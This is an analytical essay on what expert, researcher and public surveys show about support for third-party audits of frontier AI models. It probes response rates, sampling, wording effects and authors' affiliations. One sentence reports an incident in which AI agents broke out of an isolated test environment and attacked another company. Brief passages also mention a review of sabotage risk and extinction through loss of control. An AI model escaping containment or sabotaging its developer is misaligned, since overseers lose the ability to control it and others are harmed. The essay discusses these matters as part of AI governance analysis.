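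Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey. Another 29 started but didn't finish it, and the researchers excluded their answers.

People probably gave up because the survey took so much work. Respondents rated 27 measures against each of the four risks, or 108 ratings in total, and could choose "I don't know" or "Not feasible" instead of a point on the scale. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination, and could explain their answers in writing. The comments ran to about 120 pages, which the researchers read with some help from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.5.

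This table compares audits with three related measures. For each risk, it shows the share of all 76 respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that the measure would reduce that risk. The last column shows the share who put the measure in their top ten.

| Measure | CBRN | Critical sectors | Bias | Democratic processes | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 91% | 70% | 72% | 55% |
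| Pre-deployment risk assessments | 86% | 82% | 78% | 70% | 53% |
| Third-party pre-deployment audits | 87% | 79% | 79% | 62% | 64% |
| External assessment of testing procedure | 83% | 79% | 74% | 63% | 45% |

Support for audits was weakest on risks to democratic processes, where 47 of the 76 respondents agreed that audits would help. Eleven somewhat disagreed, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain the weaker support. On CBRN risks, 66 agreed, four were neutral, and six gave other answers.

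The difference makes sense given what an auditor can test before release. An auditor could check whether Larch 3, the imaginary model from earlier, gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen. It would be much harder to predict in April how the model would affect an election in November, because that depends on how millions of people use it and how everyone else reacts. Some respondents wrote that audits alone might not be enough for complex or long-term risks, which fits this explanation.

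Some experts commented that auditors might struggle to identify biases in a model, but 79% of respondents thought audits would reduce harmful bias. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, so these doubts may come from a skeptical minority.

Everyone's ratings counted equally on every risk. Only 12 of the respondents were CBRN specialists, so the 87% comes mostly from people who work on something else. The published ratings don't show whether the 12 specialists agreed with the rest.

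Strong agreement was much less common than in 2023. Between 29% (democratic processes) and 46% (bias) of the 2024 respondents strongly agreed that audits would reduce a given risk, whereas 84% of the 2023 respondents had strongly agreed that labs should commission them. Experts may favor audits without being as confident that they reduce risk, but the two surveys also reached different people. Specialists in AI safety made up only 38% of the 2024 sample, and the rest might have been less supportive of audits whichever question they were asked.

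These respondents were also less inclined to approve of everything. For example, no more than 46% thought registering large training runs in advance would reduce any one of the four risks. High scores are therefore somewhat more informative here than in the 2023 survey, where nearly every statement scored high.

### Were audits the favorite?

Audits were not the highest-rated measure for any of the four risks. On average across the risks, 77% of ratings for audits were favorable, compared with 81% for incident reporting, 79% for pre-deployment risk assessments and 75% for external assessment of testing. These gaps are too small to rank the measures with confidence.

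Forty-nine people (64%) included audits in their top ten, more than chose any other measure. Forty-two included incident reporting. If everyone had picked ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of lists.

Much of this lead came from the AI safety specialists. Of these 29 respondents, 22 chose audits and 15 chose whistleblower protections. Among the 47 respondents from other fields, 27 chose audits and 26 chose whistleblower protections. Still, more than half of this second group placed audits among the ten best measures, which the 2023 survey couldn't have shown because it mostly reached people in AI safety and governance.

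One possible reason audits did better in the lists than in the ratings is that the experts thought audits work well alongside other measures. For instance, an auditor can check a lab's own risk assessment, and employees who are free to speak can tell the auditor where to look. The experts may also have used "audit" as a catch-all and felt they could then leave out external assessment of testing. Uuk and colleagues caution that some of the differences between ratings and lists might be inconsistent answers to a long and complicated survey.

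The similar scores for audits and pre-deployment risk assessments are more puzzling, because a lab can carry out a risk assessment by itself. The experts' comments suggest that they did see a benefit in bringing in an outsider. Several warned that a risk assessment depends heavily on who does it, and that companies doing their own have a conflict of interest because they want to release the model.

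The instructions may explain this, because they told respondents to assume that every measure was well executed. The main reason to hire an outsider is that Larch might do its own assessment badly or dishonestly. If Larch's assessment is thorough and honest, an audit adds much less. The survey therefore probably understates the advantage of audits over in-house checks.

### What the instruction takes out of the question

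Uuk and colleagues gave the instruction so that people would judge the measures themselves and not the difficulty of enforcing them. To see how much it removes, suppose that a lab is about to release a dangerous model. The chance that an audit prevents this is roughly

*a* × *d* × *s*

where *a* is the chance that the lab has an audit at all, *d* is the chance that the auditor then finds the danger, and *s* is the chance that the finding stops or fixes the release.

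Under the instruction, *a* is 1 because the law requires an audit, and *s* is close to 1 because a competent regulator would presumably not let a lab ignore the result. The value of *d* is how often a good auditor could find the danger. If that is 80% of the time, audits prevent about 80% of these releases.

Without those assumptions, if half of labs commission an audit, a typical auditor finds the danger half the time, and labs act on half of the bad results, audits prevent 12.5% of dangerous releases. I made these numbers up, but an expert who believed both sets of numbers could honestly answer "strongly agree" in the survey while expecting very little from audits as labs now use them.

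The researchers acknowledge that their survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures. Several participants told them that a measure's effectiveness depended on significant "ifs".

One of these assumptions, that audits are legally required, is a large one in much of the world. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some overlap because certain rules offer a choice. Where the rules do call for independence, the requirement usually comes from financial supervision or data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's guidance requires outside experts to review the cybersecurity of AI suppliers to financial firms every year, which is very different from auditing a frontier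 model before release. The study doesn't settle the matter for frontier labs, since most are American and answer mainly to governments it didn't cover.

The assumption that audits will be done well seems equally optimistic. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside assessments of frontier AI varied substantially in scope, access and rigor. Companies often updated their systems without giving outside assessors renewed access to reassess the risk. Some cases were encouraging, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels.

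### The experts' reservations

Respondents wrote about some of these problems even though the instructions told them to assume good execution. This suggests that at least some of them rated audits lower for practical reasons. If so, the ratings reflect both how useful respondents think well-executed audits would be and how practical they think audits are, in unknown proportions.

One reservation was that auditors have no standard methods for evaluating models. Two competent auditors could test Larch 3 in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, and Larch would have a reason to hire whichever was more likely to approve the model.

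Better tests would solve only part of this, because an auditor also needs to know how much risk is acceptable. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked 166 experts about 98 statements on such limits between August and October 2024. The experts generally agreed that several parties should have a say in setting thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but they disagreed on exactly how to set them. An auditor could find that Larch 3 completes nine of 40 hacking exercises and still have no accepted way to decide whether it is safe to release.

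Experts also stressed that auditors must be independent and competent. These requirements can conflict, since the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked at the labs or depend on them for access and fees. Many respondents wanted audits to include red teaming, which makes skill even more important because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the results depend on how good the red team is.

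The survey didn't ask how much money, staff time or delay audits would involve, so respondents could call an audit effective without considering whether the same resources would do more good elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues say that someone still needs to do a cost-benefit analysis.

The paper reports that 98% of experts thought audits were technically feasible, but that figure includes everyone who did not tick "Not feasible", even those who answered "I don't know". Respondents could tick that box if they thought the science was too immature to carry out a measure robustly, but they were not asked to rate how feasible it was. The unrounded share who ticked it for audits is 2.3%, which would be 1.7 people out of 76. The researchers therefore seem to have counted ratings instead of people, with about seven of some 300 ratings marked "Not feasible". Those seven ratings could have come from anywhere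 between two and seven people.

Few respondents appear to have thought that audits were technically impossible. But respondents could still have expected audits to be slow, expensive and not very good for several years.

### Who answered, and who asked

Only about six of the respondents worked in industry, but this shortage could not by itself have created the majorities. Nine more industry respondents would have brought industry roughly up to its share of the invitations. If all nine had disagreed that audits would reduce risk, agreement would have dropped from 87% to 78% on CBRN risks and from 62% to 55% on democratic processes.

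The 227 people who didn't complete the survey matter more. For CBRN risks, the worst-case calculation used earlier for the 2023 survey puts the share of all 303 invited experts who expected audits to help between 22% and 97%. The true share may be well above 22%, but concluding that it was a majority requires assuming that the people who didn't complete the survey had views at least somewhat like those of the people who did.

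The shortage of industry respondents also meant the survey could gather little information about what it takes to give an outsider access to a model, or how often a model changes in the last few weeks before release. People who have prepared a model for release know these things, but the sample included only six of them.

Three of the survey's six authors, including lead author Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute has itself called for mandatory safety and security audits of the most advanced models, and for a licensing system in which developers must prove that a model is fit for release. The other authors came from KU Leuven, Stanford University and GovAI, which had run the 2023 survey.

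The choice of measures and participants could have influenced the results. The researchers selected the 27 measures partly by their own judgment, and their invitees included people they knew professionally and people whose papers they considered influential. Someone who thinks audits are a waste of time may have been less likely to be invited, or to complete the 108 ratings in August if they were.

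However, it's hard to see how the researchers' views could have changed the answers once people had agreed to take part. The researchers published the results for all 27 measures, including the unpopular ones, and discussed the problems with their sample. People who study a policy often favor it. That conflict justifies checking how they selected participants and worded the questions, but not throwing out the data.

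Noemi Dreksler of GovAI co-wrote both surveys, as well as the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues that argues for audits. This overlap matters more when people cite the surveys together, because two surveys by unconnected teams would be much better evidence of a consensus than two with a shared author and perhaps some of the same respondents. A survey designed jointly with people who doubt that audits work would be better still.

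### Later expert studies

Some newer studies cover related questions. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024, again with few people from industry. It looked for the issues that divided them most, such as gaps in EU rules and the role of citizens, so it is more useful for identifying disagreements than for measuring what audits achieve.

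*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a larger study of which AI risks 272 experts from around the world think should take priority. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. The results don't show whether the experts expect audits to reduce those risks.

The closest survey to the subject is *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which asked researchers and practitioners what should go into an audit of robustness, meaning an AI system's ability to keep working properly when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. Of the 1,720 people invited in 2026, 143 (8.3%) responded, and 128 of the responses were kept. Respondents rated proposed requirements from 1 to 5. The ratings could help with the lack of standard methods that worried experts in 2024, but people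 can agree on what a good audit requires without expecting it to prevent much harm.

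## What do the AI Impacts surveys show about support for audits?

The AI Impacts surveys can't show how many researchers support third-party audits, because none of their published questions is about audits. They show that many researchers worry about advanced AI and that about 70% want society to prioritize safety research more, but a person could hold both views and still oppose audits.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) contains no results about audits, outside testing or any other rule for AI companies. The 2016 and 2022 waves almost certainly didn't cover these topics either. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, project leader Katja Grace explains that she has kept the questions nearly identical and changed the survey mainly by adding to it, so an audit question from an earlier wave should have appeared again in 2023.

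AI Impacts could still have added a question about audits to its latest wave, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. But neither its summary nor the longer account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio, mentions one.

### Who answers the surveys

Before 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it expanded to six publication venues. It had working email addresses for 18,459 authors that year, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), according to Portfolio. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

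Before the main 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and none to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents to keep the survey short, so only 675 people answered the 2023 question about the pace of progress. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, so skipped answers are much less of a problem here than for the optional statements in the 2023 audit survey.

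The more serious concern is the 85% who didn't reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned toward alarmism. One possible reason, according to a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), is that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently.

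AI Impacts replies that 15% is a normal response rate for such a large survey. It cites an analysis that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. That is true, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. The worst-case calculation used earlier for the audit surveys would put the share of invited authors who wanted more priority for safety research between 11% and 95%.

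AI Impacts has better arguments that its sample wasn't skewed toward people worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey covered extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been AI safety specialists. Respondents who had given that subject little or very little thought still gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

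These checks make it unlikely that people devoted to AI safety produced the 5% figure. They are less informative about researchers who didn't respond because they think the subject is silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of nonrespondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though it doubts the number is that high.

Suppose it is that high, all of these people would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. Adding the missing skeptics would reduce this to about 53%, so the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% if skeptics made up around 16% of nonrespondents. The majority in favor of more safety research would disappear only if about a third of nonrespondents were skeptics who didn't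 want more of it.

AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invited author, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, while those who had studied in Asia gave a higher median risk of extinction. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, but those who did were about as worried as other respondents. Another commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* wanted AI Impacts to weight the answers to correct for such differences, but expected the effect to be small.

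Some critics suspect that the survey is designed to please its funders. AI Impacts replies that it has easily found funding for this work, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. It has also published the anonymized responses, so readers can check for themselves.

Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier labs were probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because their companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Even a perfectly worded question about audits would therefore have been a poor guide to opinion inside the labs.

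### The questions closest to audits

This table compares AI Impacts' 2023 results with the 2024 results reported by Portfolio. The extinction question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, meaning a lasting loss of control over its future.

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritize AI safety research more or much more | 70% | 72% |
| Would feel most optimistic with slower AI progress | 35% | 34% |
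| Would feel most optimistic with the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Would feel most optimistic with faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | 86% | 83% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Median chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |

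The AI Impacts survey question closest to audits asks how much priority safety research should have. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted it to have more, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this share rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, so most of the growth since 2016 came before ChatGPT made AI a public issue.

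AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret and policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI. Developing better audit methods would probably count, but hiring someone to audit a finished model would not. The question is also about what society should prioritize, so a respondent could want governments to fund more university research without wanting to impose anything on the labs.

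Respondents were divided almost evenly on the pace of progress. The share who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% in 2024, but no majority favored slowing down. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers don't cover the case where an audit delays one lab while its competitors continue.

The questions about future scenarios covered eleven possible harms over the next thirty years. In 2023, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share thought so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% thought so about AI worsening inequality. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points out that a scenario could score high because respondents thought it likely,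 disastrous, or both.

Researchers' greatest concerns included false information and manipulated opinion. These harms mostly threaten democratic processes, where the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues expected audits to help least.

In 2023, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Someone who doubts that users will know these reasons might want auditors to examine models more closely, but also has reason to doubt what auditors could learn, since they would have to judge a model mostly by its behavior in tests.

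All of these answers are old. The 2024 respondents replied 19 months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. That incident may have changed what researchers think about outside checks.

### How wording changes the answers

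AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording more thoroughly than either audit survey did. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

This 69-year gap is very strange because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. A gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and in 2024 it was 56 years (2042 and 2098).

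The questions differed in more than one word. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. People asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts doesn't know which difference matters most.

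The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the others received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. For machines that can do every task, people who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the headline dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each response and combine the curves.

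The extinction questions have a similar problem. In 2023, one random group of respondents gave a mean chance of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. A different random group gave a mean chance of 19.4% that this would happen through human *inability to control* advanced AI. But losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the probability of a disaster caused that way can't be higher than the total. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

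Respondents also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, down from 14% in 2022. On a separate question, the mean probability that AI advances would cause extinction rose slightly over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%. People could claim that researchers had become less worried, or that they hadn't, depending on which question they cite.

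Some changes of wording have no visible effect on survey answers. AI Impacts gave some respondents a definition of safety research with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models, and their answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

Answers about audits might be less sensitive to framing than these forecasts, because it's much easier to say whether you agree with a proposal than to estimate the year in which machines will be able to do every job. But Schuett and colleagues used only one wording, so we don't know how sensitive the answers are. They could have asked a random half of their respondents to rate a statement that labs should not deploy a powerful model until an outside auditor approves it. They could also have asked others to read about a four-month delay first, much as AI Impacts' respondents thought about surgeons and truck drivers before estimating when all work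 could be automated.

### Does worry imply support for audits?

A worried researcher is probably more likely to support audits than one who sees no danger. But to get from "researchers are worried about AI" to "researchers want third-party audits", we would need them to hold several other beliefs:

- An auditor could find the source of the danger in a model or a company before it does serious harm.
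- The lab's own tests are not good enough, or the lab can't be trusted to report them honestly.
- Competent auditors exist or soon will, and labs would act on what they found.
- The benefits are worth the delay, the expense and the risk to trade secrets, and the same effort would not do more good elsewhere.

AI Impacts' published results don't show how many researchers hold these beliefs. Suppose two conference authors both put the chance of extinction at 25% and want much more safety research. One wants an outside firm to audit Larch 3. The other thinks nobody yet knows how to test for the dangers that matter, and that an audit would only give Larch a certificate to show politicians. She would prefer a ban on training larger models. Someone more worried about a few companies gaining too much power might want Larch to publish its models for anyone to examine, while someone worried about deepfakes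 might care most about labels on generated videos.

The 2024 results show that people can worry about extinction from AI without preferring slower progress. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, according to Portfolio, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress were among the worried 51%, about a third of that group would not have preferred it. This estimate is approximate because different random subsets answered the two questions.

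In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also showed respondents computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Although 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Since many respondents called the problem very important without giving priority to work on it, we shouldn't assume that they would endorse a particular way for companies to deal with it.

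In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". These researchers might welcome audits as a way to reassure the public, or might see them as an expensive response to a misunderstanding.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

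Researchers who aren't very worried may still support audits. In 2024, 72% wanted more priority for safety research, so at least a fifth of respondents must have wanted this while putting the chance of extinction below 10%. Even a researcher who puts it at 1% might want an outsider to check Larch's claims.

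## What do other surveys of AI researchers say about outside oversight?

Four surveys of AI researchers run between 2019 and 2024 included questions about who should oversee AI, but none of their main reports includes a result on third-party audits. The closest results range from 41% support for government regulation to almost unanimous agreement that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the questions proposed and who would do the overseeing.

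### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the oldest of the four surveys, which was emailed in September and October 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the same conferences AI Impacts used for its early surveys. Of the people emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

Each respondent saw five organizations, drawn at random from a longer list. The researchers asked respondents to suppose that each organization was "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to say how much they would trust it to act in the public's best interests. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Most of the organizations received ratings from roughly 100 to 130 people.

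The researchers compared the answers with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. The public answered slightly different questions, about confidence in each body to develop or manage AI, so the order of the scores is more informative than small gaps between the columns.

| Organization | AI researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
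| An intergovernmental research body similar to CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | No figure |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Researchers trusted scientific and international bodies most, while the public gave the US military one of its highest scores.

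The paper also gives a mean of 0.98 for researchers' trust in tech companies, against 1.33 for the public. This makes researchers look much more suspicious of companies than they were, because the researchers' figure averages ten companies, including three Chinese ones that scored between 0.50 and 0.69. Without those three, the mean rises to about 1.18, and researchers rated Google and Microsoft slightly higher than the public did.

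The top two scores are weak evidence of support for outside audits. CERN is a European physics laboratory, and someone who trusts a similar body for AI may want it to build AI systems in the public interest rather than inspect companies' systems. Scientific organizations such as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the example in the question, mostly represent researchers and run conferences. The paper also notes that the most trusted bodies played a fairly small role in AI at the time, so they had had few chances to lose researchers' trust.

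The ratings of companies are even more out of date. OpenAI scored 1.50, the highest of the ten companies, about six months after it announced that it would no longer be purely a nonprofit.

### Review before publication

The 2019 survey also asked about "pre-publication review", defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change the outcome, for example by leading the team to withhold part of the research. A group could meet all these conditions without involving anyone from outside.

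Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that machine learning institutions, including companies, should practice this kind of review. About a third disagreed.

That is far below the 98% for third-party audits in 2023, even though an hour's discussion among colleagues takes much less effort than an audit. One reason may be that the question included an instruction to consider the cost, "e.g., in terms of researcher time", and the audit statement did not. Another may be that the 2019 respondents were conference authors, not safety and governance specialists, and would have had to take part in the discussions themselves. The data can't separate these explanations, but they show that even a modest precaution can meet substantial opposition among AI researchers.

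This survey also allows a rare comparison of researchers' concern about safety with their support for review. Those who wanted AI safety research to have more priority were more likely to support pre-publication review. The link was statistically significant but weak. It explained only about 3% of the variation in support, so knowing that a researcher wanted more safety research would have been little help in predicting their view of even this mild form of review.

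### Did researchers want regulation?

The least favorable result comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They analyzed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those who qualified. Many had found the survey through Twitter, and 73% worked in academia.

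Of the respondents who took a side, 41% agreed that "the development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments". Michael and colleagues intended the statement to be acceptable to anyone who wanted any regulation at all, but respondents didn't necessarily read it that way. Some commented that their answer depended on how the system was used, whether the rule covered development or only deployment, and whether general laws about privacy or energy counted.

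These researchers also set out to ask about controversial issues, whereas Schuett and colleagues were looking for practices experts could agree on. Some of the gap between the two surveys may therefore come from the choice of statements.

Opinion seemed different by 2024, at least in the United States. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US residents who had written for or presented at AI conferences for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 21 conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. Pew ran the survey from August to October 2024 and did not weight the answers, so they describe only the people who responded.

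Pew asked AI experts whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of these experts, 56% chose "not far enough" and 21% were unsure, which leaves about 23% who worried more about too much regulation. In a separate Pew survey of 5,410 US adults, a similar share, about six in ten, worried that regulation would not go far enough.

This similarity is surprising because the two groups felt differently about AI itself. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Many people evidently like the technology but still worry about weak rules.

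Pew asked a different question of a different group, so the difference between 41% and 56% doesn't show that support among researchers rose after ChatGPT. Pew's respondents chose which of two possibilities worried them more, which they could do without endorsing regulation.

The largest of the four surveys, and the most recent to appear, is by a team at University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that 4,260 authors of AI papers gave in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analyzed came from about 4% of those invited. The survey was only in English, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

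O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of the researchers' answers with 2023 surveys of the UK public. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public. But both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Beyond those three, the public was more concerned about worse customer service, while researchers were more concerned about people spending less time with each other.

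The team also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. About 11% wrote about malicious use, 10% about misuse and 9% about misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this figure as a corrective to the attention that risk receives. But because the question covered only each person's greatest worry, someone could answer "misinformation" and still, like many of AI Impacts' respondents, put the chance of extinction at 10%.

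Another 4% named regulation. This figure doesn't measure support for regulation, because the category includes both people who feared too little of it and people who feared too much.

Two-thirds of researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects in the world. This doesn't show support for audits either, since holding creators responsible could mean letting injured people sue them. Some researchers might prefer lawsuits to audits because they think a lab facing large damages will test its models carefully without an inspector, while others might want audits because a lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm.

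Almost all the researchers agreed that it is important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups. This assumes that regulators exist, and few people would probably object to it. A majority also thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, but that complaint doesn't address who checks the results.

### Trust, regulation and audits

Trust in certain bodies, support for regulation and support for audits are different attitudes, and a person can easily hold one without the others. People who say that researchers "want oversight" often treat them as one.

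Trust in an organization is a judgement about how it would use its influence. Support for regulation is a view about whether the state should impose rules on companies, which could require audits, protect privacy or ban something. Support for audits concerns only one way of checking a company's claims. A lab can hire a private firm to audit it without any law requiring it to, and the 2023 statement recommended only that.

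Three hypothetical researchers hear that Larch, the fictional lab, has hired an auditor for Larch 3. Ana approves because she thinks governments understand AI badly and hopes voluntary audits will make regulation unnecessary. Ben wants strict regulation and is annoyed because he thinks an auditor paid by Larch will help it avoid government inspectors. Chen would trust a scientific association to advise the public on AI but doubts its members could find a dangerous capability in two months of testing. Only Ben would count as a supporter of oversight in a survey on regulation, only Ana in a survey on audits, and only Chen in a survey on trust in scientific bodies.

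In the NLP survey, 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field, but only 41% wanted government regulation. Even allowing for people who took no side, a sizable group must have objected to the firms' influence without wanting governments to regulate them.

In Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Experts at universities were more likely to lack confidence in companies (60%) than those at private firms (39%), but the two groups had similar views of the government.

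I think low confidence in both governments and companies could count against independent auditors as easily as for them. If the law requires an audit, a government has to set and enforce the standard, and if the audit is voluntary, the company chooses the auditor and usually pays. Someone who distrusts both may expect either arrangement to fail, but Pew's results don't show how many experts hold that view.

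### Do such proposals usually win majorities?

If almost everyone supports outside checks on AI, the experts' agreement is less remarkable. Two surveys of other groups help with this question.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 (524 people) and 2023 (504). The officials said which policies they thought would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050.

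| Proposal | Who answered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | US adults | 89% |
| Require independent third-party review of those systems before deployment | US adults | 89% |
| Let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk | US adults | 80% |
| Stricter data privacy regulations | Local officials | 80% |
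| Regulation to ensure that deployed AI is safe, robust and fair | Local officials | 72% |
| Stronger antitrust regulations | Local officials | 58% |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | Local officials | 55% |
| Audits of AI used in hiring, to check for bias | Local officials | 52% |
| Universal basic income | Local officials | 24% |

Most of these proposals won majorities, but support could depend heavily on the details. Among the officials, 72% supported regulation to make AI safe, robust and fair, a goal that few people would oppose. Support fell to 52% for auditing hiring systems, which is a specific way to pursue part of that goal. Some officials may have objected to audits and others to government interference in hiring, so the 52% isn't a good estimate of their support for auditing frontier models.

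It may also be out of date. The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz and colleagues asked the same question both times, so their result is better evidence of a real shift than a comparison of the NLP and Pew surveys.

Verasight's second result is the closest to the 2023 expert survey, but it goes further because the public supported requiring an independent review. Majorities of both groups therefore favored outside checks. Experts may have favored them more strongly, since 84% of the 2023 experts strongly agreed, while only 53% of the public strongly supported the requirement. Even this comparison is rough, because the surveys were three years apart and used different wording and scales.

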